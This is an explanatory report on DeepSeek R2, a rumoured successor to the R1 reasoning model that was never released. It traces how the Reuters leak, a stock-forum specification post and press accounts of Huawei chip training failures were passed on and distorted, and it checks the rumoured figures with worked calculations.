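# DeepSeek R2: the rumours and reported delays of a model that was never released

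## What was R2, and what did Reuters report about it in February 2025?

DeepSeek R2 is the name that news reports and rumours gave in 2025 to the expected successor of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek (2025), an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January of that year. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Journalists and investors expected R2 for much of 2025, but DeepSeek never announced a date or specifications. It had still not done so in mid-August 2025, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek denies rumors of August launch for R2 AI model* (2025). No model named R2 has come out, and R2 does not appear in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which runs to the end of July 2026, or in the company's list of releases up to 13 November 2026. DeepSeek's next major model was V4, which appeared in preview in April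 2026.

### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. High-Flyer owned and funded the company. According to The Information, DeepSeek did not close its first funding round until June 2026, so in 2025 it was a private firm with little reason to disclose its product schedule.

High-Flyer also supplied the chips. Reuters gave this history in the February 2025 article that broke the R2 story, and Dawn's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025) reproduces it at length. The fund spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, the second with around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Chinese securities regulators wanted to know why a fund needed so many, but decided not to intervene. The second cluster was already running when the United States banned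 exports of the A100 to China in 2022.

DeepSeek published R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. It said R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated that DeepSeek's prices were 20 to 40 times lower than OpenAI's for equivalent models. Prices per token somewhat overstate the saving, because some reasoning models use more tokens than others. Adnan Masood of UST, a US technology services firm, told Reuters that R1 often used three times as many tokens for reasoning as OpenAI's scaled-down model.

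Investors reacted a week after R1's release. On Monday 27 January the Nasdaq, an American share index heavy in technology companies, fell 3%, as Lim (2025) reported for Fortune in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*. Reuters put the worldwide sell-off at more than $1 trillion. By then DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, the Washington think tank CSIS reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Share prices, especially Nvidia's, had rested on the expectation that leading AI would need ever larger purchases of the best chips, but DeepSeek had produced a competitive model while working with weaker ones. A better successor to R1 might cause another fall, and anyone who knew its release date in advance could trade on it. Chinese institutions also had a stake, since by late February at least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy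 companies said they had started using DeepSeek's models.

### Training, inference and the choice of chips

A few technical terms recur in coverage of R2. *Training* is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pre-training, the large first stage, fits the parameters to a vast amount of text. Post-training then refines the model. For R1, DeepSeek relied at this stage on large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good answers. *Inference* means running the finished model to answer users.

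Training and inference make different demands on hardware. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and they have to exchange results at every step, so one slow or faulty link can hold up the whole run. For inference, a much smaller group of chips can serve a copy of the model, and if the group fails, the operator restarts it and loses a few answers. A chip may be good enough for inference and still cause trouble in training.

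DeepSeek builds its models as a *mixture of experts*. Parts of such a model consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them to process each token. Reuters described the experts as areas of expertise that switch on when a query concerns them. This is a fair simplification, but the router makes a new selection for each token, and the experts need not match any subject a person would recognise. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for each token, so a claim about its size is unclear unless it specifies which is meant. For example, a model might have 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion, or a fifteenth, are active for each token. The chips must hold all 600 billion in memory, but the arithmetic per token is roughly that of a 40-billion-parameter model.

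*Model FLOPs utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication.) By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives:

utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

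Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, train the model above, which has 40 billion active parameters, at 500,000 tokens per second. The useful work is 6 × 40 billion × 500,000, or 120 quadrillion operations per second, out of a theoretical maximum of 300 quadrillion. Utilisation is therefore 40%. The rest is lost to waiting for data, communication between chips and faults. If utilisation drops to 20%, the same run takes twice as long, even though the chips' peak speed is unchanged.

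Because American export rules kept changing, a Chinese company planning a large model in 2025 could not be sure which Nvidia chips it would be able to buy in six months. After the 2022 ban, Nvidia made less powerful chips for China, including the H20, which Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) describes as tailored to the sanctions. Sophia (2025) reported for Reuters, in *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips*, that Washington also stopped H20 sales in April 2025, when the H20 was the only AI processor Nvidia could legally sell in China. The US government let shipments resume later that year but still restricted licences for more advanced processors, according to Hu, Nellis and Potkin, also of Reuters.

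The main domestic alternative was Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, which Chinese buyers did not need a US licence to buy. But according to The Decoder's mid-2025 article *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*, DeepSeek had tuned its models heavily for Nvidia hardware, and Chinese cloud providers found domestic chips less powerful. A year earlier, Liang had told the Chinese outlet Waves that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but "the embargo on high-end chips". In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that an attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips had failed.

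### The Reuters report, claim by claim

Reuters published its article, by Eduardo Baptista, Julie Zhu and Fanny Potkin, on 25 February 2025 (26 February in parts of Asia). Most of it profiles DeepSeek, drawing on interviews with a dozen former employees and with people in the quantitative fund business. The news about R2 takes up a few sentences near the top and comes from fewer sources.

Three people "familiar with the company" told Reuters that DeepSeek was accelerating the launch of R1's successor. That phrase could describe employees, investors, suppliers or business partners, and Reuters did not say which. Two of the three said DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in early May and now wanted it out as early as possible, but they gave no specifics, including a new date. Reuters said the details of the faster timetable had not been reported before. Readers at the time therefore had to rely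 on two anonymous people, and on Reuters' judgement of them, for the early-May plan.

It is less clear who described DeepSeek's hopes for the model. Reuters wrote that the company "says it hopes" the new model will produce better code and be able to reason in languages beyond English. It did not say who at DeepSeek had said so, or where, and it reported in the next paragraph that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. The financial site TipRanks attributed the hopes to the anonymous sources in *DeepSeek accelerating launch of successor AI model, Reuters says*. That is probably right, since DeepSeek had published nothing about R2, though the wording would also fit a private remark by someone at the company. These were aims for an unfinished model, unsupported by test results.

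DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence of whether the Reuters story was accurate. Liang did not answer the questions that Reuters sent through the company, and he had given no interview since July 2024. A person familiar with official thinking told Reuters that Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. A company under such an instruction would probably have stayed silent whether or not the story was accurate. The summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model* (2025), and the shortened version that Dawn printed on 27 February do not mention that Reuters sent questions and received no reply.

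Other outlets were keenest to repeat a comment from Vijayasimha Alilughatta, chief operating officer of the Indian technology services firm Zensar, who said that R2's launch "could be a pivotal moment in the AI industry". Nothing in the article suggests that he had seen the model. Reuters did not give R2's parameter count or price, or say which chips DeepSeek was using to train it. Figures of that kind appeared in April in an anonymous post on a Chinese stock forum.

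### How a plan became a release date

Some outlets retold the story accurately. BGR's *DeepSeek Is Rushing To Get Its Next-Gen R2 Model Out Sooner* reported the early-May plan, the wish to move faster and the lack of a new date. Others added a new date that Reuters had not given. The British trade magazine Computing put a deadline in its headline, *DeepSeek R2 expected to release before May*, but conceded in the text that there was no firm date. Macao News (2025) said R2 could arrive within two months, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek accelerates R2 model launch amid US-China AI battle* had the company "targeting a spring launch". These were reasonable guesses at what "as early as possible" would mean for a model once due in early May, but all three outlets cited Reuters or its sources, which made the guesses look like part of the leak.

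Ubergizmo (2025) attributed the report to "sources within the company", where Reuters had cited people familiar with the company. It also added that R2 might generate images and video, a claim that does not appear in the Reuters text.

The wording also became firmer over the months. TipRanks and TechNode's brief summary had already shortened "early May" to "May". On 26 June, Sophia wrote for Reuters that R2 "was planned for release in May", citing the agency's earlier report but leaving out the wish to release it sooner. By August the market-research firm TrendForce (2025) was describing a model "originally expected in May" that had faced "multiple delays", and TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems* described the launch as "originally scheduled for May 2025" and then postponed. DeepSeek had not publicly committed to a date, though "scheduled" suggests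 that it had. Any delay was therefore against an internal plan that two anonymous people had described.

Reuters reported what DeepSeek intended in February, and companies change their plans, so the report could be accurate even though May passed without R2. Refuting it would require evidence about February itself, such as a source withdrawing the account or DeepSeek denying that it had ever had such a plan. *DeepSeek Dimisses R2 Rollout Next Week* (Li, 2025) records a denial that DeepSeek issued in March, but it concerned a rumoured launch on 17 March and did not address the May plan.

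The missed May release is some evidence that the plan wasn't real, because a release was more likely with a real plan than without one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader in February thought the plan was 80% likely to be real, and that the chance of a release by the end of May was 50% with a real plan and 5% without one. When no release came, the reader would lower the 80% to about 68%. Software companies miss internal targets so often that one more miss is only weak evidence about whether the target existed.

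Later reporting raises the estimate again. According to Sophia, The Information reported in June, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, that DeepSeek's engineers had spent several months refining R2. This supports at least the existence of the project. In August the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that the launch had been delayed from May, according to Investing.com's summary, *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). The newspaper's sources may have supplied the month themselves, which would be good confirmation of the original plan, but the newspaper could also have taken it from Reuters.

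## Where did R2's specifications and release dates come from, and do they hold up?

Most of the technical figures that circulated about R2 in 2025 match a single anonymous post on Jiuyangongshe, a Chinese forum for stock investors. Some are plausible, others contradict each other, and the outlets that repeated them offered no independent evidence. The release dates came from separate rumours. DeepSeek denied one, and an anonymous person close to the company denied another.

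### The forum post of 25 April 2025

The post is stamped 12:06 on 25 April 2025, with Sichuan as its location. Its author used a pseudonym that translates as "Chasing Trends Observer", with the tagline "Veteran Crypto Investor Watching from Afar". A user called brucethemoose posted a full English translation on LocalLLaMA, an online community for people who run language models on their own computers, and added that the rumour was probably false. In that translation, the author announces R2's "imminent release" and makes the following claims, crediting many of them to a well-known organisation.

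| Claim about R2 | Support the author cited |
|---|---|
| 1.2 trillion parameters, with 78 billion doing the computation | None |
| Cost per token 97.3% below GPT-4 Turbo (an older OpenAI model) on long texts | Tests by Alibaba Cloud; a cost model from the research firm IDC |
| 5.2 petabytes of "high-quality" training data, including finance, law and patents | None |
| 89.7% accuracy in following instructions | The C-Eval 2.0 test set |
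| 82% utilisation of Ascend 910B clusters; 512 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision; 91% of the efficiency of an equally large cluster of Nvidia A100s | "Huawei Labs" |
| A score of 92.4 for picking out objects in images | The COCO image dataset |
| About 7 false detections per million when inspecting solar panels | Production lines of the solar company LONGi |
| 98.1% accuracy on chest X-rays, against 96.3% for senior radiologists | A blind test at Peking Union Medical College Hospital |
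| 83% smaller after 8-bit compression, with under 2% loss of accuracy | Chapter 4.2 of a "technical white paper" |

(A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and a petaFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second.)

The names suggest that outsiders had checked the model, but the author gave no links, test dates or report titles. The white paper is especially odd because DeepSeek had published no technical details of R2. A white paper with numbered chapters would have had to be confidential, and the author did not explain how an investor in Sichuan came to read it. The COCO score of 92.4 is also suspicious because leading systems for outlining objects in that dataset scored roughly in the 50s on the usual measure. Such a large improvement would have been major news, but the author mentioned it only as an item in a list about a language model.

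### How the claims changed as they spread

English-language outlets picked up the figures within days but credited different sources. The hardware news site TechPowerUp credited the X account @iruletheworldmo, which it called a well-known AI insider. In *DeepSeek R2 AI Model Rumors Begin to Swirl Online*, written for the technology site Wccftech, Zuhair cited Chinese media and told readers to be sceptical of the rumours. India's Economic Times cited Chinese media and "market watchers" on X in an article that survives as an Ammon News reprint, *China’s DeepSeek ups AI stakes as R2 rumours fly fast*.

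The translated post contains no dollar prices, but Zuhair reported $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. The reprint in Ammon News gives the input price as $0.7, which is probably a typo for $0.07, because AI companies normally charge more for output than for input.

On training hardware, the forum post gave only the utilisation figure for Huawei's Ascend clusters, which would be compatible with a model trained partly on Nvidia chips. It did not claim that R2 was trained wholly on Huawei's. Wccftech changed this to "Fully Trained on Huawei's Ascend Chips" in its headline, although a subheading in the same article used "dominantly". The Economic Times later reported that R2 was "100% trained" on the 910B. This addition mattered more than any other, because a leading Chinese model trained without Nvidia chips would have been evidence that American export controls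 were failing.

The meaning of the 97.3% saving also changed. On the forum, it meant that R2 cost 97.3% less than GPT-4 Turbo to run on long texts. TechPowerUp made it a saving in *training* costs and attributed the claim to DeepSeek. The Economic Times compared R2 with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper OpenAI model. NDTV's *China's DeepSeek Rumoured To Launch R2 Model, Here's What To Expect* says the South China Morning Post made the same comparison. The percentage stayed the same, although 97.3% off a cheaper model implies a lower price for R2.

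Other writers attributed the figures to more credible-sounding sources. *DeepSeek r2 Leaks!*, an article in the newsletter Superintelligence, attributed them to "an internal paper" circulating in specialist forums. In June, Dolphin Research's *Is Deep Seek R2 coming?* (2025) summarised a report by "MS", presumably the bank Morgan Stanley, with the same parameter counts (1.2 trillion and 78 billion) and Wccftech's two prices. In August, the gadget site Gizmochina attributed the parameter count to "sources familiar with its development" and repeated the 82%, 512 petaFLOPS and 91% figures together. Independent sources would be unlikely to arrive at the same three numbers, so these reports add almost nothing to the original post's credibility.

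Some later pages presented R2 as a finished product rather than a rumour. A website named *DeepSeek R2* lists the forum's numbers as the model's features. In May 2026, *DeepSeek-R2 Released* (Shah, 2026) announced a model with 198 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. PulseAugur's *DeepSeek R2 ships 32B model, rivals GPT-5 on reasoning at lower cost* instead describes a 32-billion-parameter model that does not use a mixture of experts. These cannot both be R2, and DeepSeek's change log lists neither.

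### Testing the numbers

The parameter counts are believable. V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so the forum author's R2 was roughly twice the size of V3. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro is larger still, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026). But a plausible size is weak evidence of inside knowledge, since anyone who had read about V3 could have doubled its numbers.

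At about 4 bytes of text per token, the rumoured 5.2 petabytes of training data would be about 1,300 trillion tokens. That is nearly 90 times the 14.8 trillion that Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records for V3's base model. Even at 10 bytes per token, the ratio would be about 35. The figure makes more sense as the size of the data before filtering, or if most of the data was images and video, which take far more space than text. However, the rumour's author called it a high-quality corpus and described its contents as finance, law and patents.

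**Computing power.** The rule of thumb from the previous section, six operations per active parameter per token, gives the length of a training run. Suppose R2 had 78 billion active parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as V3:

6 × 78 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

If the cluster actually achieved 512 petaFLOPS, as the post implies, the run would take about 13.7 million seconds, or 159 days, which is long but possible. The rule leaves out some of the work, notably part of the attention calculation, in which the model relates tokens to one another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the omitted attention work at about 2% for its own model. The gap is wider for V3, where DeepSeek's measured computing speed is 12% to 26% higher than the rule would give for the number of tokens processed. A similar correction would lengthen R2's run to between 180 and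 200 days.

The timetable is tight. For R2 to be ready on 25 April, DeepSeek would have had to start a 159-day run by mid-November 2024, before it had released V3, and earlier still to leave time for post-training. The post's 512-petaFLOPS cluster would also have been slower than the one DeepSeek already had. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, reports 385 to 432 trillion operations per second from each of 2,048 Nvidia chips, depending on how much of the attention calculation one counts. That comes to about 790 to 885 petaFLOPS in total. DeepSeek could have had reasons to train a bigger model on a slower cluster, such as a shortage of Nvidia chips, but 512 petaFLOPS would not have been a breakthrough.

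The data and computing claims cannot both be taken at face value, because one pass through 1,300 trillion tokens at 512 petaFLOPS would take almost 38 years.

The rumoured 82% utilisation is very hard to believe if it means model FLOPs utilisation. Huawei's own Pangu Team reported 30.0% in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) for a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They started from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and improved on it by cutting the traffic between groups of chips, scheduling communication to overlap with calculation, and moving experts between chips to even out the load. It would be surprising if DeepSeek had achieved nearly three times Huawei's utilisation on Huawei's hardware.

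The same team had reported a utilisation of over 50% on 8,192 Ascend chips a month earlier, in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). That model is dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters, so the chips do not have to send tokens between experts. R2 was supposed to be a mixture of experts, so the 30% is the better comparison. On Nvidia chips, DeepSeek reported 43.7% for V3, or 38.9% on the stricter count of attention.

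"Utilisation" may mean something else, though. Operators of computing clusters also use the word for the share of chips assigned to a job, or the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can count as busy while it waits for data from other chips, so 82% on such a measure would be unremarkable. The journalists who repeated the figure treated it as evidence of how fast Ascend chips could train a model, but it would be weak evidence of that on either of these measures.

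The translated rumour claims that 8-bit quantisation shrank the model by 83% with an accuracy loss below 2%. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so going to 8 bits saves 50% from a 16-bit start and 75% from a 32-bit start. To save 83% from a 16-bit start, DeepSeek would have had to store each weight in under 3 bits or remove some weights altogether. According to brucethemoose, other translators wrote "sub-8-bit" instead of "8-bit". That would resolve the contradiction, but an accuracy loss below 2% at under 3 bits would be a much bolder claim. The saving might also be smaller than the bit counts suggest, because DeepSeek already used 8-bit arithmetic in training V3, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

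The author added that the compression would let R2 run on edge devices, such as phones and cameras. At 16 bits each, 1.2 trillion parameters occupy 2,400 gigabytes. An 83% reduction leaves about 400 gigabytes, far more than the memory of such devices.

The prices Zuhair reported look like V3's. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged about $0.07 per million input tokens for V3 when the text was already in its cache, and $0.27 when it was not. If so, somebody relabelled these two input prices as an input price and an output price. The 97.3% may have the same origin, since $0.27 is exactly 97.3% below $10, OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens on GPT-4 Turbo. This would explain how a precise saving could circulate for a model with no announced price, but it is an inference from matching numbers, and the forum author credited IDC instead.

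If $0.27 were the real price of R2's output, it would have been 88% below the $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1's, even though R2 would have needed about twice as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek might have found savings elsewhere or sold at a loss, but neither the post nor the later reports explain how it could have charged so little.

### DeepSeek rumours and Chinese share prices

DeepSeek was not publicly traded, so investors who wanted to bet on it looked for listed companies that supplied it or used its models. These "DeepSeek concept" stocks rose 29.77% in three trading days after the Chinese New Year holiday, according to a newspaper article of 14 February, *节后A股 DeepSeek成“最靓的仔”* (2025). More than 20 of the companies issued notices about abnormal movements in their share prices between 10 and 12 February.

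A false report of a business link with DeepSeek could therefore make money for anyone who held shares in the company named. Yicai Global's *Investing in Deepseek?* (2025) reported that companies were responding to such rumours by 8 February. By 21 February, twelve mainland-listed companies had publicly said they were not working with DeepSeek, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025). Caixin also described how false claims about partnerships appeared in the answers of DeepSeek's own chatbot, which gave people new material to post online.

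The R2 rumour offered similar opportunities. The forum post names LONGi, a listed company, as a place where R2 had performed well. TechPowerUp's version adds a list of Chinese suppliers that does not appear in the translated post. It credits Tuowei Information, for instance, with handling over half of DeepSeek's orders for supercomputing hardware. Tuowei had already featured in the February rally, according to Yicai Global's *Cloud services and all-in-one machines have become the main line* (2025). Anyone who believed the list had a reason to buy shares in the suppliers it named.

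The post deserves less trust because it appeared on a stock forum, where people can profit from an exciting claim before anyone has checked it and an anonymous author loses little if it is false. There is no evidence that this author owned any of these stocks or wanted to move their prices. The author may have believed the figures, copied them or got them from a chatbot.

### The release dates: 17 March and 15–30 August

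The first precise release date came before the forum post. Li reported that on 11 March, Sina Technology, a Chinese news outlet, cited a source who said DeepSeek would release R2 on 17 March. The cryptocurrency news service PANews also carried the date, and Binance (2025) repeated it, claiming that R2 had achieved "breakthroughs" in programming and multilingual reasoning. These claims were close to the hopes Reuters had reported two weeks earlier, so the Sina rumour may have been an embellishment of that story.

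DeepSeek responded the same day. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that 'R2 Will Be Released'* (2025) reports that the company's official account for business enquiries posted in user groups, "Clarification: The release of R2 is fake news." This informal denial was a response to the claim about 17 March, although taken literally it could mean that no R2 was coming at all. DeepSeek did not address whether it was developing such a model. The date passed without a release.

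The forum post prompted new predictions in late April. The Economic Times expected R2 "this week" and NDTV "in the coming days", but neither prediction came true. NDTV also wrongly described the Reuters article as a March report that R2 would launch in April.

In August a rumour said R2 would be released between 15 and 30 August. Gizmochina wrote that the rumour came from a conversation with DeepSeek's own AI model. A chatbot is a poor source for a release date because it generates likely text from its training data and any web pages it is given, and it has no access to its maker's plans unless that material includes them. By August the web was full of speculation about R2, so the feedback loop that Caixin had described in February could easily have produced the dates. Investors still seem to have taken the rumour seriously. Gizmochina linked it to a 20% rise in the shares of Cambricon, a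 Chinese maker of AI chips.

The denial came within hours from an unnamed person. Gizmochina's follow-up article cited "a source close to DeepSeek" who ruled out a launch in August. TechNode attributed the denial to a person familiar with the company's plans and noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly, although its headline attributed the denial to DeepSeek itself. The source was right about August, but readers could not judge how close the person was to the company, and DeepSeek could have disowned the statement without contradicting anything it had said in public.

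Ruling out an August launch, if anything, gave the impression that work on R2 was continuing. Gizmochina went further and reported that R2 was real and "under active testing", without saying who had confirmed it. The Information's June report was better evidence that the project existed.

Neither denial addressed the specifications posted on the forum. DeepSeek's March statement came six weeks before the post, and the person quoted in August was talking about timing. Gizmochina's follow-up repeated the 82% and 512 petaFLOPS figures in the same article as the denial, as evidence that DeepSeek was training R2 on Huawei's chips.

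## Why was R2 delayed, according to the press?

Two news organisations did most of the original reporting on R2's delay. The Information reported in June 2025 that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, did not think the model was good enough to release. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train it on Huawei's chips. Both relied on anonymous sources, and many outlets that summarised their reports changed the stated reason for the delay.

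### The Information's report of 26 June

The Information reported two separate claims, which Sophia summarised for Reuters. Two people with knowledge of the situation said that DeepSeek had not settled on a release date because Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance, and that its engineers would keep refining the model until he approved it. Employees of large Chinese cloud companies, which run DeepSeek's models for business customers, said a shortage of Nvidia chips could slow R2's adoption after release. Most of the companies' customers ran R1 on H20s, the chips covered by the April ban. DeepSeek had already given some cloud companies technical specifications to plan for R2, which suggests that it had at least decided roughly how large the model would be.

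The cloud employees were well placed to know how many chips their own companies had, but they were talking about inference. In Sophia's summary, they do not claim that DeepSeek lacked the chips to finish the model. Several outlets nonetheless blamed the delay on the shortage. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) that the restrictions were holding up R2's development, and Tom's Hardware reported in *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia H20 restrictions* that a lack of H20s had stalled it. SiliconANGLE made the strongest claim in *DeepSeek's newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025), that DeepSeek could not improve R2 with the chips it had.

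The Information's headline, "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls", implies that export controls delayed R2, although the article's opening lines are about adoption. In a Chinese summary for the financial site Anue, Duan (段) attributed the delay to Liang's dissatisfaction and wrote that the chip shortage might hamper deployment after the release.

It is less clear whether the shortage also held up training. TechNode and Tom's Hardware both reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 50,000 Nvidia chips, 30,000 of them H20s. That figure is more plausible as an estimate of all the chips DeepSeek could use than as the number used in one training run, since DeepSeek reported using 2,048 for V3, the model underneath R1. If the estimate is even roughly right, a ban on buying more H20s would not have prevented DeepSeek from training a successor. In *DeepSeek Debrief*, an analysis for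 the research firm SemiAnalysis, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) argued that export controls had greatly limited China's ability to run models at scale but had not hindered training to the same extent, citing recent models from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

A shortage could still have slowed DeepSeek down, because a lab runs many experiments before the final training run. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model.

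### The Financial Times report of 14 August

Seven weeks later, the Financial Times' *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025) gave a different main cause. The number of sources varied by claim.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| After R1's release, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's | Three people |
| Persistent technical problems led DeepSeek to train R2 on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for inference | The same three people |
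| Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but no training run on Ascend succeeded | Two people |
| These problems were the main reason R2 missed its May launch | One person |
| Labelling the training data also took longer than expected | Another person |

Three people described the move back to Nvidia, but only one said that the trouble with Ascend was the main reason R2 was late. The person who mentioned data labelling gave a cause unrelated to chips. Labelling means having people write, sort or grade examples for the model to learn from, and it would have taken just as long on Nvidia hardware. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei responded to the newspaper.

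It is also unclear what the two people meant by a successful run. DeepSeek's runs may have crashed, finished but produced a poor model, or been too slow to be worth continuing. The sources gave no dates or chip counts and did not say whether the trouble came in pre-training or post-training. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei* noted that nobody outside DeepSeek knew whether R2 had even finished pre-training.

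The article cited industry insiders who said that Chinese chips in general suffered from poor stability, slower connections between chips and inferior software. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* also described these as general weaknesses, but Tom's Hardware presented them as the faults DeepSeek had encountered. They are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of what went wrong with R2.

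### Why training on Ascend was harder than inference

DeepSeek kept Huawei's chips for inference after it had given up on them for training. This makes sense given what a cluster has to do in training, where it repeats the following steps many thousands of times:

1. The chips divide a batch of text between them. In a mixture of experts, different chips hold different experts, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it, and the results have to travel back.
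2. The chips compare the model's predictions with the real text and work backwards through the model, calculating how each parameter should change.
3. Chips that hold copies of the same parameters combine their calculations, so that every copy receives the same update.
4. The chips start on the next batch with the updated parameters.

In training, every chip has to finish its share of a batch before the next batch can start, whereas in inference separate copies of the model run independently.

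A large cluster breaks down often even if each chip is fairly reliable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each chip fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 5,000 chips would then have a failure about every nine hours. Engineers regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint and go back to the last one when something breaks. If they save every hour and need half an hour to restart, each failure sets training back about an hour, and the cluster spends nearly 90% of its time making progress. If each chip instead fails once a year, failures come about every hour and three-quarters, and that share drops to a little over half. Cunningham assumes a range of 40% to 75% for a large cluster of Chinese chips.

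Steps 1 and 3 move a great deal of data between chips, and adding more chips does not necessarily help, because it also adds traffic. A system's total speed is therefore a poor predictor of how well it trains models. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, beat Nvidia's comparable system on raw arithmetic speed, according to Huawei's figures in SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025). A system of that size suits inference because it can hold a whole copy of a very large model, but a training run may need many such systems to stay synchronized.

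**Software.** To train on Ascend, DeepSeek's engineers had to get calculations they had tuned for Nvidia's chips working with CANN, Huawei's software toolkit. These included the backwards pass in step 2, which inference does not need. Small numerical errors are also more dangerous in training than in inference, because they can end up in the parameters and affect every later step instead of spoiling a single answer. Engineers may not notice until the model has stopped improving, and then they have to work out whether the problem is in the chips, Huawei's software or their own code.

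DeepSeek used an 8-bit number format called FP8 in training V3, but the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in mid-2025, had no built-in support for it. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek has gotten around this for inference by converting its finished models to INT8, which uses 8-bit whole numbers. Training a model in a different format is much harder than converting a finished one, so to train R2 on the 910C, DeepSeek would probably have had to go back to 16 bits or develop a new method.

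Cunningham's estimates suggest how much these problems matter in combination. Nvidia's GB300 is estimated to be about three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT for inference, but eight to ten times as fast as either the 950DT or the older 910C for training. These figures come from a model of the hardware, and the GB300 and 950DT are newer than anything DeepSeek could have used in early 2025. Still, the larger gap in training is consistent with DeepSeek's decision to split training and inference between Nvidia and Huawei chips.

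A shortage of Ascend chips is a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 chips of the 910 series in 2025. Epoch considered this too few to train the largest models, but DeepSeek had trained V3 on only a tiny fraction as many Nvidia chips.

Huawei's Pangu Team had trained a large model on Ascend chips, but that team worked for the chipmaker and had adapted its model and software to the hardware. DeepSeek was moving a system built for Nvidia and hoped to release the result by May. Its reported failure is therefore evidence that switching to Ascend was hard in 2025, not that the chips could not train large models.

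### How the Huawei story changed

The Financial Times wrote that officials had "encouraged" DeepSeek to use Ascend. Semafor kept that word, but other outlets used stronger ones. TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* said the government "pressured" the company. SiliconANGLE wrote that authorities "told" DeepSeek to use the chips, and according to TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek's R2 model delayed as Beijing pressures the lab to ditch Nvidia* (2025), government pressure "forced" it to abandon Nvidia. The wording affects who seems responsible for the delay, because a company can refuse encouragement, or accept it in the hope that the chips will work, but it can't refuse an order. Beijing may well have applied more pressure than "encouraged" suggests, but the outlets that used stronger words cited no additional source for them.

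SiliconANGLE also changed the date, reporting that the instruction followed Washington's ban on H20 sales in April. The Financial Times had placed the encouragement after R1's release in January, which fits the rest of the story much better. If DeepSeek had turned to Huawei only in mid-April, it would have had a few weeks to train and test a model due in May, and would probably have been late on any hardware.

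SiliconANGLE credited the three anonymous sources to Reuters as well as the Financial Times, which could lead readers to think that two news organisations had confirmed the story independently. The Reuters item, *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025), is a single sentence relaying the Financial Times report.

Other retellings named particular chips. TweakTown blamed the Ascend 910C and reported that DeepSeek was switching to H20s. The technology site The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, also reported that DeepSeek started again on H20s. The Financial Times didn't specify either chip for R2's training. The 910C is a reasonable guess because it was Huawei's best chip, but the H20 is a weaker one because its reduced arithmetic speed hurts training more than inference, and DeepSeek reportedly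 also had faster Nvidia chips.

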